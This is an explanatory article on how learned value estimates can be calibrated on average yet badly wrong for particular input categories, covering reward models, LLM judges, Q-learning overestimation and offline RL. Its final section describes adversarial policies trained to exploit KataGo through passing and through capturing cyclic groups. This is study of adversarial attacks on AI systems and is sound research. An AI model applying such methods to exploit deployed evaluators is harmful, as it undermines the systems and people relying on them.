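# Calibration of AI systems' value estimates across categories of input

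## What a value estimate claims, and how an average hides its errors

A learned evaluator is a trained component of an AI system that scores how good something is or will turn out to be, such as a position in a game, an answer to a question, or a course of action. Go programs use these scores to choose moves, companies tune chatbots to raise them, and researchers with too many answers to grade by hand have a second model grade them. Anyone who relies on such a score treats it as a prediction of an outcome that nobody has observed yet, and a score read this way is a value estimate.

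Value estimates can match outcomes on average over a large test and still be far too high for one kind of input, such as a board pattern or topic that rarely appears in the test. Describing this error precisely requires a few definitions, several from statistics and weather forecasting. It also requires specifying which outcome each estimate predicts, because that differs between systems more than is apparent from their scores.

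### Three evaluators and the outcomes they predict

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the European Go champion 5–0, relied on a value network, a neural network that predicts future reward or the chance of winning from a given state. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained theirs on games that the program played against itself. They scored each game +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost, and adjusted the network to reduce the squared difference between its output and the result. Go as AlphaGo played it has no draws, so an output of 0.6 means an 80% chance of winning. Silver and colleagues wanted to predict the result under perfect play, but nobody can compute that for Go, so they trained the network to predict the result when AlphaGo's strongest move-picking network plays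 both sides. An estimate that is accurate for those games can be badly wrong for a game against somebody who plays differently.

Their first attempt at training also failed. They used complete games from an online Go server, in which successive positions differ by a single stone and share one result, and the network memorised the games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. Training instead on 30 million positions, each from a separate self-play game, brought these errors to 0.226 and 0.234.

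Chess games can also end in draws. AlphaZero, a successor that learned several board games, scores a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) describes its value output as an estimate of the expected result, so an output of 0.6 is consistent with 80% wins and 20% losses, or with 60% wins and 40% draws.

A reward model is a network trained on human preferences to score the answers of a language model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to rank answers to the same prompt, and trained a reward model to predict which answer the contractors would prefer. The usual formula turns the scores r of answers A and B into a probability:

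$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A score difference of about 1.39 gives a predicted 80% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, because only the differences between scores matter. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw reward score as an absolute measure of quality. Newer systems keep this design. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, describes a reward model built this way from a language model with 72 billion parameters.

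The contractors' preference is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the target outcome, which is whatever the evaluator's users care about. A user who asks for medical information presumably wants it to be true, but a contractor may prefer a well-written false answer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their method fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

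An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare answers in place of a human rater. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) asked thirteen such judges for the probability, from 0 to 1, that a given answer was correct. They compared these numbers with correctness labels, which came from answer keys, from running code and, for two of the eight kinds of task, from rougher measures of overlap with a reference text. This is the most direct of the three cases because the judge's estimate is already stated as a probability and the outcome is yes or no.

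### Calibration and how to measure it

An evaluator is calibrated if its estimates agree with outcomes. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should turn out correct. With S for the estimate and Y for the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), the condition is

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = s) = s \quad \text{for every value } s.$$

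A single game cannot confirm or refute a value estimate of 0.8, because its outcome is either 1 for a win or 0 for a loss. Testers therefore measure calibration over a set of inputs, and the result depends heavily on which set they choose.

The calibration gap of a set is its average estimate minus its average outcome, so a positive gap means overestimation. Sign conventions vary between papers. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025), a study of evaluators for mathematical reasoning, also treats overestimation as positive. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) subtracts the estimate from the outcome, so overconfidence is negative in its figures.

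To draw a reliability diagram, a tester sorts the estimates into bins (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and plots each bin's success rate against its average estimate. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration, and points below it indicate overestimation. Guo and colleagues drew such diagrams for two image classifiers. An older five-layer network stayed close to the diagonal. A 110-layer network classified more images correctly, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagrams do not show how many inputs each bin holds.

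Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For n inputs in M bins, where bin B<sub>m</sub> holds |B<sub>m</sub>| of them,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{average outcome in } B_m - \text{average estimate in } B_m \bigr|.$$

The absolute value prevents an overestimate in one bin from cancelling an underestimate in another. Inside a bin nothing prevents it.

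The Brier score is the mean squared difference between estimate and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (s_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. An estimate of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the input succeeds and 0.64 if it fails, while an evaluator that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. In Afrin and Shihab's main experiment, the unadjusted probabilities of eight judges scored an average of 0.414 over eight kinds of task, considerably worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always outputting 0.5. Those judges were small models, of 1 to 7 billion parameters, and each test split held only 24 answers, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models in use.

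A low calibration error does not prove that an evaluator is useful. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worked through ten forecasts for occasions on which it rained three times. A forecaster who gave a 30% chance of rain every time would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but the forecasts would not help anyone predict which occasions would be wet. The Brier score does separate this constant forecast from the actual forecasts, which distinguished wet occasions from dry ones. On Brier's original scale, which runs to 2 instead of 1 and where lower is better, the constant forecast scores 0.42 and the actual forecasts score 0.19. Park and colleagues raise the same worry about evaluators of reasoning, because one that always returned the average success rate would have no binned calibration error.

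Most real evaluators fall between the constant forecast and the ideal. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) explains that a model can ignore part of its input and still be calibrated, because calibration only requires its estimates to be right on average over the inputs it doesn't distinguish.

### The right order with the wrong numbers

Estimates can rank inputs correctly without being calibrated. Squaring a set of calibrated estimates turns 0.9 into 0.81, 0.8 into 0.64 and 0.5 into 0.25. The order stays the same, but every one of these numbers is now too low. Any strictly increasing transformation preserves the order, but it destroys the calibration if it changes the numbers. Afrin and Shihab prove that these transformations also leave AUROC unchanged. AUROC is a common measure of ranking, defined as the chance that a randomly drawn success scores higher than a randomly drawn failure. Estimates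 with a good AUROC can therefore be very well or very badly calibrated.

Some calibration errors are easy to repair. Temperature scaling uses one parameter, which engineers fit on held-out data, to stretch or shrink all of a classifier's confidences. It can improve calibration a lot, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that it doesn't change the classifier's accuracy.

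Whether any of this matters depends on the use. A program that writes sixteen answers and keeps the one with the highest score needs only the order. A program that decides how many answers to write needs the probability. Park and colleagues give the formula: if each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then reaching at least one success with probability C takes

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1 - C)}{\log(1 - p)}$$

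attempts. For C = 0.99 and an estimate of p = 0.80, three attempts are enough. If the true probability is 0.44, the program needs eight, and the three it actually makes will include a correct answer only about 82% of the time.

### Nine hundred ordinary inputs and a hundred rare ones

Suppose an evaluator outputs 0.80 for each of 1,000 test inputs. 900 of them are ordinary, and the other 100 belong to a rare input category, a set of inputs that share some describable property. The ordinary inputs succeed 84% of the time and the rare ones 44%, so 756 + 44 = 800 of the 1,000 inputs succeed.

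| Inputs | Estimate | Success rate | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 ordinary | 0.80 | 0.84 | −4 points |
| 100 rare | 0.80 | 0.44 | +36 points |
| All 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Later use, half ordinary and half rare | 0.80 | 0.64 | +16 points |

All the estimates fall into one bin, where small underestimates on 900 inputs cancel large overestimates on 100. The reliability diagram therefore shows a single point on the diagonal, the ECE is zero, and the estimates pass the aggregate test.

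The error raises the Brier score only slightly, to 0.160 from the 0.146 that an evaluator would get by outputting 0.84 for ordinary inputs and 0.44 for rare ones. A tester who sees only the 0.160 can't tell that a better evaluator was possible, because most of that figure comes from outcomes that neither evaluator could have predicted. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) make this point about Brier scores in general in *Beyond calibration*. They use the term "grouping loss" for the avoidable part of the score that calibration cannot detect. In their example, a calibrated classifier assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people, but the group could consist of one subgroup in which everybody has cancer and another in which 20% do.

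Temperature scaling can't correct this error, and neither can any other function of the score alone, because it must map every 0.80 to the same new number, while ordinary and rare inputs need different ones. Unlike a distortion that is the same for all inputs, one that varies by category can also change the ranking. A rare input scored 0.80 ties with an ordinary input scored 0.80, although its chance of success is 40 points lower, and ranks above an ordinary input scored 0.79.

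Published checks of evaluators often report a single average. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of long-term memory in AI agents, uses an LLM judge to mark answers right or wrong. Human annotators labelled 300 answers, 50 from each subset of the benchmark, and the judge was right on 92.67% of them, which leaves 22 errors. That percentage would be the same whether the errors were spread evenly across the subsets or all fell in one, where the judge would be right on only 28 of 50 answers.

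The natural remedy is to compute the gap separately for each category. Requiring the right probability for every individual input would be a stronger standard, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that this is impossible to guarantee in general, so categories are a workable compromise. Multicalibration formally requires the gap to be small in every one of a collection of overlapping categories. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar estimate how the gap varies over the input space when nobody has listed the categories in advance.

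The evaluator is unchanged in the table's last row. If w is the share of rare inputs, the overall gap is 0.40w − 0.04, which is zero at the test's 10% share and 16 points when rare inputs make up half the total. Afrin and Shihab rightly call calibration a property of a distribution of inputs and not of the judge. Passing a test is therefore evidence of calibration only for the mix of inputs that the testers happened to draw.

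For any learned evaluator, we need to find out where it is wrong and what moves inputs toward those errors. A gap of 36 points does no harm in a category that never comes up, but the mix of inputs may change because a product finds new users or an opponent looks for positions that the evaluator misjudges. The system may also shift the mix itself by choosing whichever option has the highest estimate, through searching moves, sampling many answers or training. An option can get the highest estimate because it is good or because it belongs to a category that the evaluator overrates, and it is impossible to tell which from the estimate alone.

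## Atari value networks: how choosing the highest estimate inflates it

Choosing the highest estimate can inflate it through random error alone, even when the evaluator doesn't systematically overrate any category of input. The effect is easiest to see in the programs that learned to play Atari 2600 games in the mid-2010s. These programs take the highest of several estimates at every move and again during training, where the inflated estimate is used in the next round of learning. The games also take little compute to run, so researchers could compare the estimates with the rewards that followed.

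### What a Q-network predicts

A reinforcement learning program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step it observes a state (in the Atari work, the last four frames on the screen), takes an action with the joystick or fire button, and receives a reward based on the change in score. A rule for choosing actions is a policy. The program looks for a policy with a high discounted return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

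$$R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

Atari agents usually use a discount factor γ of 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates these values for the best possible policy. After each step, which yields a reward r and leads to a new state s′, the program moves its estimate Q(s, a) a little towards a target:

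$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The second term is the program's own estimate of everything that happens after the next step. Researchers call learning from such an estimate bootstrapping. AlphaGo's value network instead learned from the results of finished games.

DQN, the deep Q-network that DeepMind published in 2015, uses a neural network to estimate Q for each available action. These estimates predict discounted reward, so they are not confined to a scale from 0 to 1, and their calibration gap is in units of reward.

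### Why the highest of several unbiased estimates is too high

Suppose a state has ten actions, all with a true value of 0, and each estimate equals the true value plus an independent error from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest estimate is the one with the largest error. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54, so the target is too high by 1.54 on average. The average excess is 0.56 with two actions and 1.82 with the 18 actions of the full Atari set.

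The general argument is short. Let a* be the action that is truly best. Whatever the errors turn out to be, the maximum is at least as high as the estimate for a*, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a Q(a)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[Q(a^*)\right] = \text{true value of } a^*.$$

The two sides are equal only if a* always gets the highest estimate. If errors sometimes put another action ahead, the average highest estimate is above the true maximum.

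*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) proves that choosing the highest estimate can inflate it even when the errors aren't random or independent. If m actions have the same true value and the errors in their estimates sum to zero with a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For ten actions and C = 1, this minimum is 1/3, which occurs when nine estimates are 1/3 too high and one is 3 too low.

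In the example with normal errors, the calibration gap averages zero over all ten actions but 1.54 over the chosen actions. A tester who checked only randomly drawn actions would therefore miss the inflation.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decision analysis. Managers who choose the project with the highest estimated value should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even if all the estimates are unbiased. The same is true for anyone who samples many answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score. The shortfall shrinks as the true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler reaffirmed this finding in a 2007 correction to some of the paper's numbers.

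Their remedy is a Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. Suppose the true values of ten projects have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and so do the errors in the estimates. The highest estimate then averages 2.18, but the project behind it is worth only 1.09 on average. Halving every estimate removes this average overestimate without changing the ranking.

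The raw estimates in this example are unbiased because they are right on average among projects with the same true value. Calibration requires them to be right on average among projects with the same estimate, and only the halved estimates meet that requirement. The right factor depends on how large the errors are compared with the spread of true values, and this ratio may differ between categories. If a category's errors have a standard deviation of 3, the factor should be a tenth, so halving would leave its estimates five times too high.

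### How the error reaches earlier states

Bootstrapping passes the excess on to earlier states. Suppose no action in a chain of states ever earns a reward, so every true value is 0, and all ten actions in a state lead to the same next state. In the last state that offers a choice, the highest estimate averages 1.54. The target for the state before it therefore averages 0.99 × 1.54 = 1.52. New errors in that state's estimates add another 1.54, so its highest estimate averages 3.06. One state earlier the average is 4.57, and far enough back it levels off at 1.54/(1 − 0.99) = 154. Real training averages some of these errors away, so the example shows how the excess grows but doesn't predict its size.

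The multiplier 1/(1 − γ) suggests that a lower discount factor should reduce overestimation. Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, tested this with a DQN that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. At γ = 0.999, the starting position had a true value of about 181, and the network overestimated it by 1,459. At γ = 0.97, the true value was about 34 and the overestimate was 3.5, and the network balanced the pole just as well. They warn that a lower discount factor may prevent a network from learning the best policy in other tasks, because it gives distant rewards almost no weight.

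The excess varies from state to state, which matters because a uniform excess would leave the order of the actions unchanged and wouldn't affect play. In one demonstration, van Hasselt and colleagues gave ten actions identical true values and fitted a polynomial for each action to the values at a handful of sampled states. Although the sampled values were exact, the highest of the ten curves was above the truth almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial passed through all the sampled points but produced larger overestimates, because it was further off between them. The errors were also larger where the samples were further apart. When bootstrapping spreads errors like these, states that lead towards poorly sampled regions can look better than states that don't.

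In *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, Lee (2026) derives separate bounds for positive and negative errors, and shows that the maximisation step can amplify positive errors, while negative errors have a tighter bound. These are upper bounds, so individual training runs may behave differently.

### Overestimation in 49 games

When DQN appeared, nobody knew whether overestimation was common in practice or harmed play. The Atari games were a favourable setting for DQN because they were deterministic and the network was flexible. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained a separate network on each of 49 games for 200 million frames. At regular intervals they let the program play 125,000 steps and averaged its highest value estimate in each state it visited. After training they ran the best policy again, added up the discounted rewards that followed each visited state,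 and averaged these sums. The calibration gap is the difference between the two averages.

DQN overestimated values in all 49 games, by varying amounts. In Pong it overestimated only slightly and still played optimally. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor its estimates grew so large that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale, and its scores dropped as the estimates began to rise sharply.

The timing alone doesn't prove that the overestimates caused the drop, because Q-learning with neural networks can be unstable for other reasons. The better evidence is that learning in both games became much more stable when the researchers changed only the training target, to one that reduces overestimation. But their measurements give a single average per game, so they don't show which kinds of state each network overrated most.

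### One network to choose, another to evaluate

The maximum inflates the target because the same errors determine both which action is chosen and what value it gets. Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates and trains them on different experience. One set picks the action and the other supplies its value. In the ten-action example, the first set still picks the action it overestimates most, but the second set's error for that action is independent of the choice and averages zero, so the target is right on average.

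DQN already had a second network of a kind. To keep its targets stable, it computes them with a target network, a frozen copy of the online network (the one in training), and refreshes the copy every 10,000 steps. Double DQN uses this copy as the second set of estimates:

1. The online network scores every action in the next state s′.
2. The program picks the action with the highest score.
3. The target network supplies the value of that action.
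4. The program multiplies this value by γ and adds the reward r.

With θ for the online network's parameters and θ<sup>−</sup> for the copy's, the target is

$$r + \gamma \, Q\bigl(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta); \theta^{-}\bigr).$$

Van Hasselt and colleagues kept all other settings as DQN's developers had tuned them. In games that started from positions taken from human play, the median score over the 49 games rose from 47.5% to 88.4%, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score. Further tuning raised it to 116.7%. Scores fell in some games, and in a separate test from the ordinary starting positions, the Centipede score fell from 63% to 21%.

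Double DQN's two networks are not very independent, because one is an older version of the other and they are identical just after each refresh. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) reports that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, where the programs earned no reward. The paper's own algorithm trains two value functions that share most of a network but have separate output layers and learn from different batches of experience. Each function's training target uses the action that function rates highest, but takes the other function's value for that action. This algorithm overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games and played better in 47. Its aggregate score, an average over the middle half of the results, was 31% higher.

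More separation reduced the estimates further but didn't improve play. When Nagarajan and colleagues used two entirely separate networks, the estimates were often too low, and the advantage over Double DQN was 23%. Also giving each network its own store of experience lowered the estimates again and substantially harmed play in a test on eleven games.

Double estimators are prone to underestimation because errors in the first set of estimates sometimes lead them to choose an inferior action, whose lower value they then take from the second set. Wagenbach and Sabatelli found errors in both directions in a three-by-three grid with random rewards. The true value of the starting state was about 0.36, but Q-learning estimated it at 14.75 and Double Q-learning at −7.58.

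*On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that a program can get stuck on an estimate that is too low. In its example, one action in state A earns 1.1 and stays in A, and the other earns 1 and leads to state B, where every action earns 1 forever. With a discount factor γ = 0.99, staying is worth 110 and leaving is worth 100. Suppose the current estimate for A is 100.16. Staying then appears to be worth 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.16 = 100.26, barely more than leaving. If each action's estimate has a random error between −1 and 1, the program picks the wrong action about 38% of the time. The average value of its choices is again 100.16, so the estimate stays there.

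In simulations with normally distributed errors, nearly a third of runs had not found the better solution after 200,000 updates. Ren and colleagues also prove that the worse solution is the true value of some policy, here one that keeps making the mistake. An estimate can therefore be accurate for the policy behind it and still stop the program from finding a better policy.

Several later methods try to control both overestimation and underestimation. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) describes some that average several value functions to reduce the errors, and one that adjusts the number of functions during training to remove the bias.

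### Learning from a fixed dataset

A program that keeps playing can correct some of its overestimates. It tries the overrated action, gets less reward than it estimated and lowers the estimate. Offline reinforcement learning removes this check because the program learns from a fixed record of earlier decisions and cannot try actions itself. People use offline learning where experiments would be slow or dangerous.

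The Q-learning target takes a maximum over all actions in the next state, including actions that nobody took there. Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021) explain in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* that the network has to extrapolate to these actions, and its estimates for them can be arbitrarily high. Suppose the recorded action has an estimate of 5 and two unrecorded ones have estimates of 3 and 9. The maximum is 9, so training raises the estimate of the preceding state. A neural network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so this update may also raise the 9, and the estimates can then grow without limit.

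Gulcehre and colleagues trained Double DQN on recorded Atari games and compared its value estimates with the returns its policies earned. Double DQN overestimated severely, and more so with less data. Its second network doesn't solve this, probably because both networks extrapolate from the same records. Their alternative doesn't take the maximum during training. It learns the value of the recorded behaviour and picks the action with the highest estimate only when it is put to use. This greatly reduced overestimation. The alternative scored about as well as Double DQN on the full dataset and considerably better on small parts of it.

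Estimates for unrecorded actions are hard to test, because a held-out part of the same dataset doesn't contain those actions either. A network's estimates may match the recorded outcomes very well and still be far too high for the actions the program will choose.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) handles this category by making the estimates deliberately pessimistic. During training, the method lowers the estimates of actions that the learned policy favours and raises those of actions in the data. These changes largely cancel for common actions, but the estimates of unrecorded actions are only lowered. Under certain conditions, such as the policy changing slowly, the policy's estimated value is guaranteed not to exceed its true value.

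*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) examines a drawback of this guarantee. Ignoring approximation error, the size of the underestimate depends on the chi-squared divergence between the learned policy and the recorded behaviour. For a policy that always takes the same action in a state, this divergence is 1/p − 1, where p is the action's share of the recorded choices. It is 1 for an action that makes up half of the record and 99 for one that makes up 1%. The method therefore most underestimates good actions that earlier decision makers rarely took. In tests on two simulated robots with a mixture of expert and random data, it performed worse as the random share increased.

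### Bellman calibration

Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, first posted in December of that year, aim for estimates that are right on average instead of safely low. They consider a single fixed policy and a finished evaluator v, which estimates the policy's return from each state. The record usually comes from a different policy, so these returns are not in the data. Van der Laan and Kallus compare each estimate with a one-step target instead, and call v Bellman calibrated if

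$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R + \gamma \, v(S') \mid v(S) = v(s)\right].$$

To check this for an estimate of 10, a tester collects all the states with that estimate. Suppose γ is 0.9, the policy earns an average reward of 0.5 from these states, and the states it reaches next have an average estimate of 9. The average target is then 0.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6, so the estimates are 1.4 too high.

Bellman calibration requires estimates to match their targets only on average among states with the same estimate. If half the states rated 10 have a target of 14 and the other half a target of 6, the evaluator passes, as in the earlier example with a hundred rare inputs. A stricter condition would require every state's estimate to match its own target, but that is very hard to check in a large state space, where most states appear in the data once or not at all.

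The targets also contain estimates, so passing the test doesn't guarantee accurate long-run values. Van der Laan and Kallus prove that

$$\text{value error} \le \frac{\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma}\,(\text{calibration error} + \text{refinement error}).$$

The refinement error is the error that remains after the best possible correction that uses only the original estimate. C measures how far the policy drifts from the states in the data and is 1 if it doesn't drift. At γ = 0.99 the factor in front is at least 100, so even with no refinement error, the bound allows a value error of 10 when the calibration error is 0.1.

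The correction adjusts only the evaluator's output. It sorts the states into bins by their original estimates and replaces each bin's estimates with the bin's average target. This changes the estimates of the next states and therefore the targets, so the procedure repeats until the estimates settle. If the data come from another policy, it gives more weight to recorded actions that the policy under study would take more often than that policy did. It combines these weights with a model of the targets, so that the averages are right if either the weights or the model is right.

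With B bins and n recorded transitions, the calibration error shrinks at about the rate √((B/n) log(n/B)), apart from errors due to the weights, the model and stopping early. The guarantee holds even if the evaluator's design can't represent the true values, a case the usual theory excludes. It requires calibration data not used in training and weights with an upper limit. An action that the policy takes but that isn't in the record has no finite weight, so the guarantee doesn't cover the unrecorded actions that cause the worst overestimates offline. Like temperature scaling, the correction can't separate categories that share the same estimates.

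In synthetic tests where training had stopped too early, the correction reduced the mean squared error of the values by about 20%. Van der Laan and Kallus also tried it with eleven policies on better-trained evaluators for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Calibration error fell to 77–79% of its original level, but the error in the policies' estimated overall value fell only to 98%.

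## Go programs and the ring-shaped groups they misjudge

The Atari averages didn't show which states the networks overrated most. In Go, researchers have found a category, involving ring-shaped groups, that is simple to describe and in which the estimates of a very strong program, KataGo, are almost completely wrong. David Wu published KataGo in 2019, and many amateurs and professionals use it to analyse their games. Researchers also trust its estimates. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026), a study that pairs written Go commentary with checkable facts, treats KataGo's win estimates as the ground truth.

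### How KataGo learns to estimate its chances

KataGo's neural network has a policy head, which gives each possible next move a probability, and a value head, which estimates the chance of winning from the current position. Before each move, KataGo runs a tree search. Each step of the search, called a visit, follows promising moves to a new position, gets the value head's estimate there, and averages it into the estimates of the moves that led to it. At 4,096 visits, KataGo bases its move on about 4,096 such estimates, while at one visit it uses the network without search.

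KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its value head learns to predict who wins each game, and its policy head learns to imitate the moves the search rated highest. The network in the main experiments was trained on about 57 million games.

During training, correcting errors in a rare category barely improves the Brier score. If the value head gives one position in a thousand a 99% chance of winning when the true figure is 50%, correcting that error completely lowers the score by only 0.49² × 0.001, or about 0.0002, which is less than a slight improvement in ordinary positions would lower it.

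Self-play can also hide an error. If both sides use the same network and it rates a capturable group of stones as safe, the opponent may never try to capture it. The group survives, its owner wins, and the result matches the estimate. As with AlphaGo's value network, the estimate can be accurate for self-play games and still misjudge the position.

### Capture and cyclic groups

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and removes it from the board. A group with two separate enclosed spaces, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

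Most groups in Go branch like a tree, but a cyclic group loops around and connects to itself, usually with some enemy stones inside the ring. Like any other group, it needs enough liberties or two eyes to survive, and an opponent who surrounds it can capture it.

### An opponent trained against one program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for KataGo's weaknesses by training a second program to beat it. This attacker started from a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its search used KataGo's policy head to predict KataGo's replies, so the researchers had to be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but they didn't use its weights.

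A random player would lose every game against a strong program and learn very little, so the attacker began by playing an early version of KataGo. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a later version, and eventually to the strongest version, with increasing amounts of search.

The first attacker exploited KataGo's passing. A game ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules in these games, territory doesn't count if it contains stray enemy stones. The attacker left such stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without removing them. In 250 games without search, the value head always put KataGo's chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move. KataGo won three of those games, or 1.2%, so the calibration gap was more than 98 percentage points. The attacker's own value head, in a much smaller network that had trained on such games, predicted that the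 attacker would win 98.6% of them, and it won 98.8%.

The researchers stopped this attack with a hard-coded rule against early passing. They then trained another attacker against the patched program, and it learned to capture cyclic groups. It won all 1,048 of its games when KataGo played without search. When KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a level at which Wang and colleagues estimate that it is much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 95.7% of 1,052 games. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

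The attacker plays Go at a novice's level, ranking at about 17 kyu over more than 2,300 games on a public server. It typically starts by placing a small group that looks dead. KataGo forms a ring around this group, and the attacker gradually surrounds the ring. In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, KataGo had until move 189 to save its ring, and a player with only a few months' experience might have found the moves to do it.

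### Over 99% until just before the capture

For most of a lost game, KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence. The estimate then fell sharply, often one move before the attacker captured the ring. Wang and colleagues don't give a calibration gap for these games, but KataGo won only 4.3% of them at 4,096 visits, so an estimate of 99% was about 95 points too high.

They did report the prediction loss, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability the evaluator gave to the actual result. An estimate of 50% has a loss of 0.69 whoever wins. An estimate of 99% has a loss of 0.01 if the program wins and 4.6 if it doesn't. In the games that KataGo lost, its prediction loss was far above the self-play level for most of the game and came close to that level only 40 to 50 moves before the end. Selecting games that the program lost would raise the prediction loss of even a calibrated evaluator,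 but the selection makes little difference here because KataGo lost nearly all the games.

More search helps only if it reaches the capture, because until then it averages mistaken estimates from the same value head. The Go expert picked ten positions in which KataGo had its last chance to win but chose a losing move at 1,600 visits. At 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But an attacker trained against deeper searches set longer traps. In its games against KataGo at ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after the last chance to avoid defeat, compared with 6.4 in games with less search. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits for each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

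### Positions that differ by one stone

Wang and colleagues built pairs of nearly identical positions to test whether the ring itself causes the network's errors. In one pair from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring. The change altered the score by at most one point and did not affect the best moves or any group's safety or number of liberties. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two positions very differently. A tester can detect such an inconsistency without knowing who is winning. The consistency checks for chess engines in the next section use the same idea.

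The researchers then compared the network's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, for the ring and the broken ring. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board. Earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared this network with a later one that had trained on ring positions. These channels showed nothing unusual in a control pair where neither position had a complete ring. Wang and colleagues warn that the error may begin earlier in the network, because the two networks already differed noticeably around layer 21.

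### Wu's explanation

Wu, posting as lightvector in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, suggested that the network learns something like a procedure that starts anywhere in a group, follows the stones in every direction, and adds up liberties and eyes until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so the procedure would keep going round and count the same liberties again.

Suppose a ring has four liberties and the enemy stones around it have seven. If neither group has eyes, the ring will run out of liberties first and be captured. Counting the ring's liberties twice gives eight, which makes it look safe.

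Wu estimated that the simple procedure works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. Many large rings in the remaining data are safe anyway because they have enough liberties or eyes. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to learn a harder procedure that handles rings correctly.

The misjudgement is well established. Wu and others confirmed the attack on KataGo, and human players have used it against other leading programs, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt. The one-stone comparisons are good evidence that the ring causes the misjudgement. The repeated counting is a conjecture, which Wu presented as a belief and an oversimplification. The activation differences are consistent with it, but they show only roughly where the network processes rings differently, not what it calculates there.

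### Adding rings to the training games

Wu began fixing these misjudgments in mid-December 2022. He started about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions selected from the attacker's games. He also spent hours adding contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. KataGo plays these games to the end, so their results can correct the value head.

The repair worked against the original attacker, which by May 2023 won only 5.9% of 2,000 games against KataGo without search and none of 50 games at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then continued the attacker's training against the repaired networks, using about half as much computing as its original training. The retrained attacker won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, though in a slightly different way. Its win rate against the unrepaired network fell from 97% to 56%, which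 suggests that the two networks don't misjudge exactly the same rings.

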